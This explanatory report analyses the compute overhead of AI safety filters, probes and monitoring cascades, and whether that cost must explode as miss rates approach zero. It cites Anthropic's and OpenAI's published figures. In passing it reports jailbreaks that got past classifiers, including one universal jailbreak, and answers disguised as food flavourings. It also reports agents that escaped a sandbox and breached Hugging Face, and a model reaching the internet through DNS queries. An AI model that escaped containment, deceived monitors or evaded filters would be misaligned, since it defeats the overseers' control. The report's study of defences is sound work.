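# The compute cost of AI safety filters, and whether it grows without limit as the target approaches certainty

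## What is a safety filter, and what does running one cost?

A safety filter is a program that runs beside an AI model, inspects its inputs or outputs, and can stop a harmful exchange or pass it on for closer review. Developers also train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get round this training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured the effect of filters at the AI developer Anthropic. A model with refusal training alone blocked 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, and the same model with two filters blocked about 95%.

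Safety filters use computing power on everybody's traffic, nearly all of which is harmless. Overhead is the filters' compute as a percentage of the compute used by the model they monitor. A common argument is that overhead must grow without limit as a developer demands fewer and fewer failures. Judging that argument requires knowing what a filter does with its compute and what counts as a failure.

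### Where a filter can sit

The earliest filter, an input filter, reads the user's request before the model starts to answer and decides whether to let it through. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers that count words and run on an ordinary processor with small language models that run on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The cheapest of the language models cost 45 times as much per request as a word-counting classifier. An input filter can't check what the model goes on to write. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer drifts, several paragraphs in, into instructions for making a poison.

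An output filter covers that gap, but it has to work fast. Language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and chatbots show each token to the user as it appears. A filter that waited for the full answer would act too late, so a streaming filter computes a new score after every token. The filter that Lenin and colleagues built stops the answer when one token scores at least 0.975 on a scale from 0 to 1, or when two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. Some harmful information can still reach the user before the filter stops the answer. When Sharma and colleagues cut off roughly 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts at the point where their filter would have acted, 117 of the fragments already contained harmful information. Output filters can also read the answer together with the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++*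 that this helps against users who tell the model to disguise its answer in code, for instance by calling chemical reagents food flavourings.

A filter can also use the model's activations, the long lists of internal numbers the model computes while producing each token. An activation probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness, without needing a second model to process the text.

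Agents are models that carry out tasks by sending emails, moving money or running code. The harm may lie in one of these actions, which a filter on the conversation can miss. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that checks the user's request and the agent's final reply, and states explicitly that the system does not inspect the steps in between. Blocking the reply does not reverse a forbidden payment the agent has already made. Other designs do inspect the steps. LlamaFirewall, as Majhi and colleagues describe it, combines a check for planted instructions, an auditor that reads the agent's written reasoning, and static analysis, which examines code without running it. A monitor is a filter that follows reasoning and actions over a whole task and raises alerts, often after the fact.

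### Misses, false positives and the threshold

Most filters produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the filter acts. The miss rate is the share of harmful exchanges that get through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the filter blocks. The table shows a hypothetical filter at two thresholds, applied to 1,000 harmful and 1,000,000 harmless exchanges.

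| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through | Miss rate | Harmless, blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 950 | 50 | 5% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 990 | 10 | 1% | 10,000 | 1% |

Because there is so much more harmless traffic than harmful traffic, most blocks are wrong even in the first row. In the second row, about ten out of eleven blocks affect innocent users.

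Both rows use the same amount of compute. Lowering the threshold reduces misses without using more compute, and at a threshold of zero the filter blocks everything and misses nothing. So it only makes sense to ask how much compute a low miss rate requires if the false-positive rate is fixed. The cost curve here shows the least compute needed to reach a given miss rate at that fixed false-positive rate.

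Setting a stricter threshold takes no extra compute, but it makes a filter refuse more legitimate requests. Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype with thresholds that favoured robustness, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. For the later version, they first set limits on false positives (for example, at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on one set of ordinary multi-turn conversations), then picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Pal and colleagues met the same trade-off when choosing a model. The smallest one they tried let through 11% of a set of generic attacks, compared with 15% for the model they deployed. They rejected it because it approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, while the deployed model approved 99% or more.

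### Where the compute goes

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that the hardware multiplies with the input. Each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the rule of thumb that a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. The rule covers both reading and writing, and *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) applies it to both prompt and answer tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number of active parameters.

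Most GPU-based filters are themselves language models, so the rule applies to them too. The factor of two cancels, which leaves:

overhead ≈ (filter parameters × tokens the filter reads) ÷ (model parameters × tokens the model processes)

A model with 200 billion parameters needs 400 billion operations per token. A filter with 8 billion parameters that reads every token once needs 16 billion, so it adds 4% to the compute.

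A filter's overhead depends as much on token counts as on model sizes. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found an average of 19,323 tokens in the input and 607 in the answer. On similar traffic, a filter that reads both would spend nearly all its compute on the input. An 8-billion-parameter filter that read only the answers would process about 3% of the tokens, and its overhead would drop from 4% to roughly 0.12%.

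A probe needs very little compute by comparison. One dot product of width 10,000 takes 20,000 operations per token (10,000 multiplications and as many additions), or one 20-millionth of the 400 billion. Probes that read every layer of a model need more compute. Cunningham and colleagues put such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model at about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

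The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to the earlier ones. The compute for this step grows with the length of the conversation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* adds a term for it, 2 × layers × context length × width. This term grows in proportion to a model's width, while the parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width, so long conversations add proportionally more compute to a small filter than to a large model. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter filter has 32 layers of width 4,096 and the 200-billion-parameter model has 160 layers of width 10,000. At a context of 100,000 tokens, the overhead is then about 6%, compared with 4% under the simple formula.

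### Why the real figure differs

The cost of running a model includes the time GPUs spend moving numbers in and out of memory, as well as the operations they perform. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens in parallel, so the chip can use each parameter it fetches for thousands of tokens. But the model writes one token at a time, and needs all the parameters again for each one. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) reports that with one to eight conversations in progress, a chip performs one to eight operations per byte fetched, while an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, needs about 300 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

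The remedy is batching, which advances many conversations in the same step. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares it to one trip to a warehouse that fills many orders. A streaming filter has to follow the answer token by token, so it depends on batching as much as the model does. When Lenin and colleagues timed their filter on one H100, a step took 22.2 milliseconds for a single conversation and 23.7 milliseconds for 64 at once, because with few conversations most of the time went to the fixed overhead of launching work on the chip. A small operator running one conversation at a time therefore uses almost as much GPU time as a busy one running 64, and the 4% from the formula will look much too low to them.

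The filter also takes up memory. Pal and colleagues use a model with about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any token. Only the active parameters count in the overhead formula, but the GPU has to hold all 30 billion.

Caching can change the overhead more than any of this. Models store intermediate results for text they have already read so they don't have to process it again, and filters can do the same. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter filter checks an average Claude.ai answer ten times while the model writes it. The overhead stays near 4% if a cache lets the filter read the long prompt only once, but reaches about 39% if the filter has to read the prompt all ten times. The cache takes up memory, which *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* puts at about 20 gigabytes for a 128,000-token conversation with a 70-billion-parameter model. A smaller filter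 needs less memory per conversation, but it needs a cache for every open conversation.

Some filters write as well as read. They produce a few sentences of reasoning before the verdict, and each of those tokens needs its own slow step. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites an earlier measurement in which free reasoning added 170.7% to the filter's running time, and reasoning limited to one sentence added 34.9%. (Both figures compare the filter with a version of itself that does not reason. The effect on the whole system would be much smaller.)

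Users notice delay, and the operation count doesn't determine that either. A streaming filter on its own hardware can score one token while the model writes the next, and it then slows the answer only if scoring a token takes longer than writing one. In practice, filters often add some delay. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports that a streaming filter on an 8-billion-parameter model raised the wait for the first token from 103.5 to 127.2 milliseconds and the time for each later token from 18.8 to 21.1. For a 1,024-token answer, that adds about 2.4 seconds to the roughly 19 seconds it would take without the filter.

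Input filters have less time to run, at least when the model can't start until the check is finished. Pal and colleagues allowed 100 milliseconds per check. Models accessed through OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers could not consistently meet this limit, mostly because of network and serving delays. A larger model run on the team's own machines let through only 7% of the generic attacks, about half as many as the model they chose, but it took 150 milliseconds rather than 95. They therefore accepted a higher miss rate to avoid keeping users waiting, rather than to save money on compute.

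A published overhead may not measure computing operations. Sharma and colleagues, for example, estimated their 23.7% overhead from average token counts and Anthropic's list prices, assuming caching, so it is a ratio of prices.

### Running costs and one-off costs

The costs above recur with every exchange. Building and testing a filter also costs money, but a developer pays for that once per version, regardless of traffic.

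Training a filter can take little compute compared with running it. Lenin and colleagues trained their English filter, which has 0.8 billion parameters, on two H100s in 4.6 hours plus 62 minutes, or about 11 GPU-hours. At the speed they report for 64 conversations at once, the finished filter screens about 110 million tokens in the same GPU time. That is about 180,000 answers of average Claude.ai length, which a service producing a million answers a day generates in about four hours. The comparison somewhat understates the compute for training, since it leaves out generating more than half a million example responses.

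Testing takes more human labour than computing. It is mainly done by red-teaming, in which a developer invites or pays people to try to defeat the system and so find its weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues paid out $95,000 in a bounty programme for jailbreaks, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that testers spent 1,736 hours on their production system. These amounts are significant for a small company, but $95,000 spread over a billion exchanges is about a hundredth of a cent each.

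A developer who confuses one-off costs with running costs will misjudge the cost of a filter, in either direction. A large testing budget is a poor guide to the cost of serving an extra user, and a filter that was cheap to train may still be expensive to run if it reads every token of every long prompt. Some "one-off" costs also recur where attackers keep learning. Lenin and colleagues attack their own filters every week to harden them, and they incur that cost even if traffic stays flat.

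## What does the claim that safety costs go to infinity say?

The usual claim is that perfect safety would take infinite compute, so nearly perfect safety must take an impractically large amount. For safety filters, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every check misses some harmful cases.
2. Missing fewer of them takes more checking, and so more compute.
3. No finite amount of checking brings the miss rate down to zero.
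4. So the compute bill has no upper limit as the permitted miss rate, ε, approaches zero.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Because requests have a limited length, only finitely many different filters can run within a given budget, say a trillion operations per request. One of them has the lowest miss rate, and by premise 3 that rate is above zero. Any target below that rate needs a bigger budget. The same reasoning works for every budget.

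But the premises don't determine how much bigger the budget has to be. The claim that reaching the target would be "ruinously expensive" is separate, and depends on how the required compute grows between today's miss rates and the target.

### Blocking everything is cheap

Taken literally, premise 3 is false. A filter that blocks every request misses nothing and doesn't have to read what it blocks, but it is also useless. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in Google's handbook on keeping online services reliable, jokingly describes the same problem in software so hardened against failure that it runs very stably but no one wants to use it.

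Holding the false-positive rate fixed, as the cost curve does, rules that filter out, but a fair comparison also has to hold fixed what the model can do and which requests it accepts. Suppose a bank replaces its chatbot with a menu of 500 answers that its staff have checked. No harmful answer can get out, no filter has to run, and if customers mostly ask about opening hours and card limits, few will complain. The bank has reached zero misses with little compute by giving up its general-purpose model.

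Premise 3 becomes much more plausible when usefulness is held fixed. A toxicology student and a poisoner may send exactly the same question. A filter that sees only the text can't tell them apart, however much compute it uses, so it must block both or pass both, and the limit on false positives may force it to pass them.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes an exception. It contrasts classifiers with verifiers, which accept a change to an AI system only when they can prove that the change is safe. A sound verifier can bring the risk to zero and still accept some changes, but it needs a mathematical definition of "safe", which nobody has for a conversation about pesticides.

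### Who has made the argument

People seem to make this argument about the compute that filters use mostly in informal remarks. Similar arguments that have been published are about other costs.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that lasting AI safety is impossible, defends something close to premise 3. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared lasting safety to a perpetual motion machine, because the safeguards would have to work every time, however capable the AI became and whoever attacked it. He said experts tend to reply that they could solve the problem with more grant money, more time and a smarter team. His argument is about whether anyone can reach zero misses. Getting close to zero can still be easy, as with friction, which engineers can't eliminate but can greatly reduce with inexpensive bearings. His argument therefore leaves open how much compute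 it would take to reach one miss in a million.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) is the nearest published version of the whole argument. It argues that the more damage an AI system could do, the lower the probability of catastrophe society will tolerate. Yao borrows a rule from industrial risk analysis, in which the acceptable probability is proportional to D^(−α), where D is the potential damage and α is at least 1. With α = 1, a system that could do ten times the damage must be ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe, which adds one nine to the safety target. Yao then argues that the cost of verifying safety grows exponentially with capability, so more capable systems would need stricter guarantees just as those guarantees became impractical to verify.

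For high-impact systems Yao puts the requirement at one error in a billion. Even at that rate, an AI making 1,000 decisions a second would fail every 11.6 days, or about 31 times a year. (This counts every wrong decision as a catastrophe, which is a lot to assume about 1,000 decisions a second.)

The exponential growth Yao describes is in the resources needed to prove a system safe. A developer can run a filter on every request without proving how rarely it fails, so the result doesn't apply to the compute needed to run the filter. The preprint also makes sweeping claims, including that safe AI through machine learning is a logical contradiction, and Yao says the computer checking of its core theorems is still in progress.

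*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a related but weaker argument. It argues that the work AI systems do grows in proportion to compute, while the capacity to verify that work grows more slowly, because human attention is scarce and verification tools and experience take time to build. Since the bottleneck is largely people, the argument applies to filters mainly where they pass suspicious cases to human reviewers.

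### Three curves that all go to infinity

"Goes to infinity" can describe at least three relations between overhead and the miss rate.

On a logarithmic curve, overhead is proportional to log(1/ε), so each tenfold reduction in ε adds the same amount. This happens if each extra check uses the same amount of compute and catches 90% of what the earlier ones missed.

On a power curve, overhead is proportional to (1/ε)^k for some exponent k, so each additional nine multiplies the overhead by 10^k. That factor is about 3.2 when k = 1/2 and 10 when k = 1.

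An error floor means that adding compute stops lowering the miss rate at some level above zero. If one harmful request in 10,000 uses a cipher that none of the checks can decode, running more of the same checks won't catch it.

The table starts each curve at an overhead of 1% for a miss rate of 1 in 100. The figures are hypothetical.

| Miss rate | Logarithmic | Power, k = 1/2 | Power, k = 1 | Floor at 1 in 10,000 |
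|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 3.2% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 10% | 100% | never passed |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5% | 32% | 1,000% | out of reach |
| 1 in 1 million | 3% | 100% | 10,000% | out of reach |
| 1 in 1 billion | 4.5% | 3,162% | 10,000,000% | out of reach |

The logarithmic column is 0.5% × log₁₀(1/ε), and the power columns are 1% × (0.01/ε)^k. The last column applies a logarithmic curve to the gap between ε and the floor.

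At one miss in a million, filters on the logarithmic curve use 3% as much compute as the model itself, which many companies wouldn't notice. With k = 1/2 the filters use as much compute as the model, and with k = 1 they use a hundred times as much. In all three cases, the compute required goes to infinity as the miss rate approaches zero.

The logarithmic curve rises so slowly that its growth to infinity has no practical meaning. If a service receives a million harmful requests a year, a miss rate of 1 in 100 million would mean one miss per century on average. The overhead at that rate would be 4% on the logarithmic curve, 1,000% with k = 1/2, and a million percent with k = 1.

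An error floor is harder to plan for, because it can look like a logarithmic curve until the developer gets close to it. In the table, the two have the same overhead at 1 miss in 1,000. Even at 1.1 misses in 10,000, just above the floor, the overhead is only about 2.5%. A developer who had measured overhead down to 1 in 1,000 couldn't tell whether reaching one in a million would add 3% or be impossible. Getting past a floor requires a different kind of check, such as a filter that can decode the cipher, and the table doesn't show how much compute that would take.

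### The march of nines

The best-known remark about the effort needed to make AI reliable fits the logarithmic curve. Andrej Karpathy, who led the self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that getting from a demo to a product is a "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and then come the second, the third and the fourth. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said. He guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or roughly two years each.

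Some retellings of Karpathy's march of nines make the work grow faster than he said. Zabihi (2025), in *The March of Nines*, a post on the blog of a company that sells AI filters, writes that Karpathy claims each nine takes as much work as all the previous ones combined. A few paragraphs later, Zabihi quotes Karpathy's actual words, which contradict this. In Zabihi's version, the total doubles with every nine, which is a power curve with k ≈ 0.3. Compute would rise from 1% at 1 in 100 to 16% at one in a million and 128% at one in a billion. With equal work per nine, it would reach 3% and 4.5%.

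Karpathy was talking about engineers' time, most of which is spent once, as a team finds pockets of bad behaviour and patches them. A car with five nines of reliability might run a neural network no bigger than the one in a car with two, and then the compute per mile wouldn't change. His rule is also an impression from one long project, and he wasn't sure how many nines that project had covered. So the march of nines is weak evidence about filter overhead, but people who cite it to show that costs explode are wrong, because it suggests the opposite.

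*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same shape in an economic model of two rival countries that agree to pause AI development. Gan assumes that the monthly risk of a catastrophe is proportional to e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each tenfold cut in risk therefore takes another 2.3 units of knowledge (the natural logarithm of 10), however low the risk already is. At the model's normal pace of 0.086 units a month, each tenfold cut takes about 27 months.

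Faster learning takes disproportionately more compute in Gan's calibration. Half of the normal learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety research. To learn twice as much in the same year, a developer would have to raise that share ninefold, from 5% to 45%. The curve is logarithmic in time but much steeper in compute. Gan's numbers are illustrative, but the distinction matters for any claim about "effort", because each nine can require the same amount of work but a different amount of compute.

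### Safety as a power of compute

A less comfortable curve appears in Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. They model developers who race to build a powerful AI system and divide their compute between performance and safety. For each developer,

s = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

where X is the compute spent on safety, p is the system's performance, and A, α and θ are constants. The result, s, is the odds against a disaster. If s = 99, the odds are 99 to 1 and the chance of a disaster is 1%.

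When disasters are rare, their probability ε is close to 1/s. If performance stays the same, X must then grow in proportion to (1/ε)^(1/α). Jensen and colleagues set α = 1/2 in one of their main illustrations, which gives a power curve with k = 2, so each additional nine multiplies X by 100. A safety budget that starts at 1% for a risk of 1 in 100 would reach about 100 million percent at one in a million, far higher than any in the table. The table's two power columns correspond to α = 2 and α = 1.

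The value α = 1/2 is an example and was not measured. Jensen and colleagues take the power-law form from experiments on how neural network performance improves with compute. They assume that safety behaves similarly, citing a few safety benchmarks, but acknowledge that there is far less research on this. They also model the compute that goes into making a whole system safe, so the compute for a filter could follow a very different curve.

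Their model reproduces the original claim in an unusual form. If one developer's compute gets cheaper and its rivals' doesn't, the probability of a safe outcome eventually approaches 1, but only as the price of that developer's compute approaches zero.

When θ is positive, the formula makes safety harder to achieve as performance improves. With θ = 1 and α = 1/2, doubling the performance halves the odds against disaster, and restoring them takes four times the safety compute. The formula also implies that if safety compute stays fixed, s grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a nearly useless system is almost perfectly safe, like the filter that blocks everything.

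Google's handbook also gives a factor of 100, saying that an improvement in reliability "may cost 100x more than the previous increment". If an increment means a nine, this too is a power curve with k = 2, and it contradicts Karpathy. But Google doesn't define the increment, and the same chapter treats availability targets of 99.99% as fairly ordinary, which would be strange if each of those nines had multiplied the cost by 100. The sentence is better read as a warning that some improvements are extremely expensive. Google is counting the cost of spare machines and of engineers who could have been building new features.

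### More capability or fewer misses

In AI safety, "safety tax" often means the extra cost of a safe system over an equally capable one without the safeguards. Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *safety tax functions* is about how this tax changes as a technology becomes more powerful. How it changes as the permitted miss rate falls is a different question, but the two are easy to confuse because people describe both as costs that "keep rising".

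Cotton-Barratt distinguishes problems that stay solved from problems that don't. Builders who use fire-resistant materials can keep using them for much larger buildings, at little extra cost. Computer security is an ongoing problem, since new infrastructure opens new routes for attack. Many problems are a mixture. Error-correcting codes, for example, solve the problem of noisy signals but always reduce efficiency slightly. He expects the safety tax on a dangerous technology to rise to a peak while researchers are still working out how to make it safe, then settle at a constant level once there is nothing important left to discover. He doesn't predict whether the peak will be 0.1% of the spending on capabilities or 1,000 times that spending, but in either case the tax wouldn't go to infinity as capability grows.

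The miss rate becomes relevant when Cotton-Barratt drops the assumption that a system is either safe or unsafe. He draws a set of contours, each showing the tax needed to keep the risk below a fixed level as capability rises. At a given capability, the gaps between the contours show how the cost grows as the allowed risk falls. Suppose each contour marks a risk ten times lower than the last, and the tax is on a logarithmic scale. The contours are then evenly spaced if the cost follows a power curve, and get closer together if it follows a logarithmic curve. If there is an error floor, there are no contours below a certain risk. Cotton-Barratt expects narrow gaps where people understand a problem well and extra safety is just redundancy against accidents. He suspects the gaps are wide for AI, because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

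Under Yao's moving target, a developer needs one more nine of reliability for each tenfold rise in potential damage, so it must keep moving from one contour to the next even if every contour levels off. On the table's logarithmic curve, each step adds half a percentage point, which is manageable. With k = 1, each step multiplies the compute by ten.

Total compute also depends on how much of the traffic needs the strictest checks. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, argues that developers don't have to apply compute-heavy checks to everything, in response to the usual objection that a competitor who skips them can charge less. Using a hundred times the compute on 0.1% of actions adds only about 10% to the whole system's compute. The k = 1 curve also reaches a hundredfold increase at one miss in a million, so even the compute in that column becomes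 practical if the dangerous cases are rare and easy to pick out.

The step that picks out dangerous actions for closer checking has its own miss rate. If it overlooks one dangerous action in 1,000, and the checks that use less compute don't catch those actions either, the overall miss rate can't fall below 1 in 1,000, however much compute the developer uses to check the rest.

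## What do deployed filters and monitors cost?

The two best-known compute overhead figures for large systems come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic estimated in February 2025 that its first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the compute of the model they guarded. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its monitoring adds roughly 20%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the systems do different jobs on different traffic and the companies counted different things.

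Neither figure shows how overhead grows as misses fall. That would take measurements of the same kind of filter at two or more miss rates and the same false-positive rate. Anthropic's estimate gives only one point (23.7% overhead at a 4.4% miss rate on synthetic jailbreaks), and both a logarithmic curve and a power curve can pass through it. OpenAI's estimate doesn't give even one point because it has no miss rate. OpenAI gave no detection rates when it described its system in detail in October 2026, as the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI notes.

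### Anthropic's first classifiers

Sharma and colleagues started from a constitution, a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but blocks recipes for mustard gas. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote prompts and answers of each kind, and the team translated them into other languages and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained one filter for inputs and one for outputs on these examples, adding harmless queries from a contractor to reduce false positives.

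The team measured the effect on ordinary users in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai's free and Pro plans. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant, so the true figure could be zero or could be larger than 0.38 points. If 0.38 points is right, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 more each day.

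The 23.7% is harder to interpret because it compares list prices, which include profit. Suppose Anthropic's own costs were 40% of the price for the main model and 80% for the filter models. The filters would then add 47% to its costs. If the two percentages were swapped, the filters would add 12%. Nobody outside the company can convert the figure into computing operations without knowing the profit margins.

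Anthropic had not yet put this system into production when it published the 23.7% figure. It had tested two versions. The first was a prototype that used a lot of compute. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, which in this contest meant one strategy that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The 23.7% figure is for the later version, whose reported robustness is based on automated tests with synthetic jailbreaks.

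Anthropic then put a demo of the classifiers online for a week and invited the public to attack it with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demo was easier to attack than a real service because it graded each answer immediately, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked, and because Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. Even so, the result limits how much protection the 23.7% of extra compute could have provided, since a few determined people still got through.

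### What OpenAI's 20% covers

OpenAI gave its estimate on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. A month earlier, agents it was testing for hacking skill had escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives the compute needed for the monitoring as "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than training it. The 20% is extra compute on top of the inference that the system monitors. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* notes that this doesn't mean OpenAI devotes a fifth of its GPUs, budget or researchers to controlling its models, and that the amount of extra compute depends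 heavily on the workload.

In August the system covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens the behavior that earned rewards.) The system also covered Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, though reports differ on whether this included all inference, as The Next Web reports, or only inference with tools, as Help Net Security reports.

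OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute the system monitors. If the system monitors 10% of all inference, it adds 2% to OpenAI's inference compute, and if it monitors half, it adds 10%. The percentage increase in total compute is smaller because that total also includes training. A reinforcement learning run uses inference to generate attempts and spends the rest of its compute updating parameters. If generating attempts took 60% of a run's compute, monitoring all of them would add 12% to the run's compute.

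OpenAI also said that customers would not pay for the monitoring. A spokesperson told The Register, another technology news site, that the cost came from internal research. OpenAI has since extended a version of the system to customers who use its most capable models with tools. Diario TI and the Indian business outlet NDTV Profit both describe that version but do not report its overhead.

### How the staged system uses its compute

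On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described an expanded system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. The system is a cascade, a chain of filters in which one that uses little compute checks most of the traffic and passes only some of it to filters that use more. NDTV Profit and Diario TI describe four stages.

1. Activation probes score the model's internal numbers as it works. OpenAI sets their threshold to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms.
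2. A language model reviews what the probes pass on. It reads the agent's recent conversation, its written reasoning and its use of tools, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.
3. An investigating agent takes up the cases that the reviewer flags. It can read the agent's whole history, reconstruct the order of events, and write and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses one investigator for security, which looks for cases that need intervention, and another for alignment, which looks for behaviour worth studying even when it poses no immediate danger.
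4. For sensitive workloads, a further automated investigation compares the agent's transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs and records of earlier incidents. It then decides whether to alert a person. For workloads without this stage, the security investigator can send the alert itself.

The most urgent alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the workload automatically.

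Two exceptions affect how much compute the system needs. OpenAI sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. It also doesn't run the probes on frontier reinforcement learning or on the internal use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, without further explanation. In those two cases, the reviewer runs at the end of every turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context window. OpenAI is moving towards checking these workloads at least every 30 minutes.

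Skipping the probes could greatly increase overhead. Suppose the reviewer needs half as much compute per token as the agent it checks, and the probes flag 3% of the agent's activity. The reviewer then reads that 3% plus a random 5% of the rest, about 7.9% in total, which adds about 3.9% to the agent's compute. If the same activity skips the probes, the reviewer reads all of it and adds 50%. The average overhead would be 20% if workloads that skip the probes made up about 35% of the monitored compute. These inputs are invented, and the calculation leaves out the investigators and any repeated reading of the same context.

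In this example, the random sample makes up more than 60% of what the reviewer reads in the workloads that use probes, but it catches few additional cases. If the probes miss 100 incidents, a 5% sample will contain about five of them. The sample is more useful for estimating how many incidents the probes miss, since finding five suggests they missed about 100 in total. According to Diario TI, OpenAI takes the sample because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If the reviewer doesn't recognise these either, the estimate will be too low.

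The choice of monitoring model also affects how much compute is needed. OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna, but acknowledged that Sol had an advantage because the team had optimised the monitoring prompt for it. If Sol also uses more compute per token than the other two, this comparison comes close to measuring part of the curve relating compute to detection rate, but Diario TI reports that OpenAI left out the detection rates needed to draw it.

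A replay and a live case give some evidence of what the system catches. When OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident, its current monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the actual breach of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI ran the replay itself. It had also expanded the monitors because of that incident, so a new kind of attack would be a harder test. In the live case, in September, a model in a training run reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment through DNS queries, the requests computers use to look up internet addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

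OpenAI's overhead may now be higher or lower than the 20% estimated in August, because the system has since expanded. By October it covered every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra. It also covered all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. The August estimate appears to be the latest public figure. NDTV Profit and Diario TI don't give an overhead for the expanded system, and neither does OpenAI's December 2026 post *How we measure alignment*, which discusses what the monitors can and can't detect.

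### Overheads measured in time

OpenAI's monitors run asynchronously, so training doesn't wait for their investigations. A monitor like this can use a great deal of compute without causing any delay. Other published overhead figures measure only delay.

AttestMCP is a program that protects agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. It checks each tool call against a list of what the agent may do in that session, and verifies a cryptographic signature to make sure nobody has altered the message. Maloyan (2026) reports in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that this takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per call.

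As a percentage, that delay depends on how long the tool takes to respond. The check adds at most 0.02% to a web service call that takes 500 milliseconds, but up to 20% to a lookup on the same machine that takes half a millisecond. The 20% is the same as OpenAI's figure for monitoring, but neither percentage measures how much compute the check uses. The check is also a much simpler task than judging whether a piece of text is dangerous, since the program only has to compare a call with a list and verify a signature.

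The streaming filter in *ADTGuard* increased the wait for the first token by 23% and the time for each later token by 12%. The 23% is close to Anthropic's 23.7%, but it measures the delay before an answer begins. A developer could reduce that delay by giving the filter its own GPU, which would increase the hardware bill without changing the number of operations.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

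The table compares these figures. In each case, the people who built the system also produced the number.

| System | Overhead | Unit | Compared with | What the system looks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma and colleagues) | 23.7% | List prices | The unguarded model on average Claude.ai traffic | Help with weapons |
| Monitoring in August 2026 (OpenAI) | Roughly 20% | Inference compute | Only the inference that it monitors | Misbehaviour by agents |
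| Streaming filter (*ADTGuard*) | 23% and 12% | Time | The wait for the first token, and for each later one | Harmful text |
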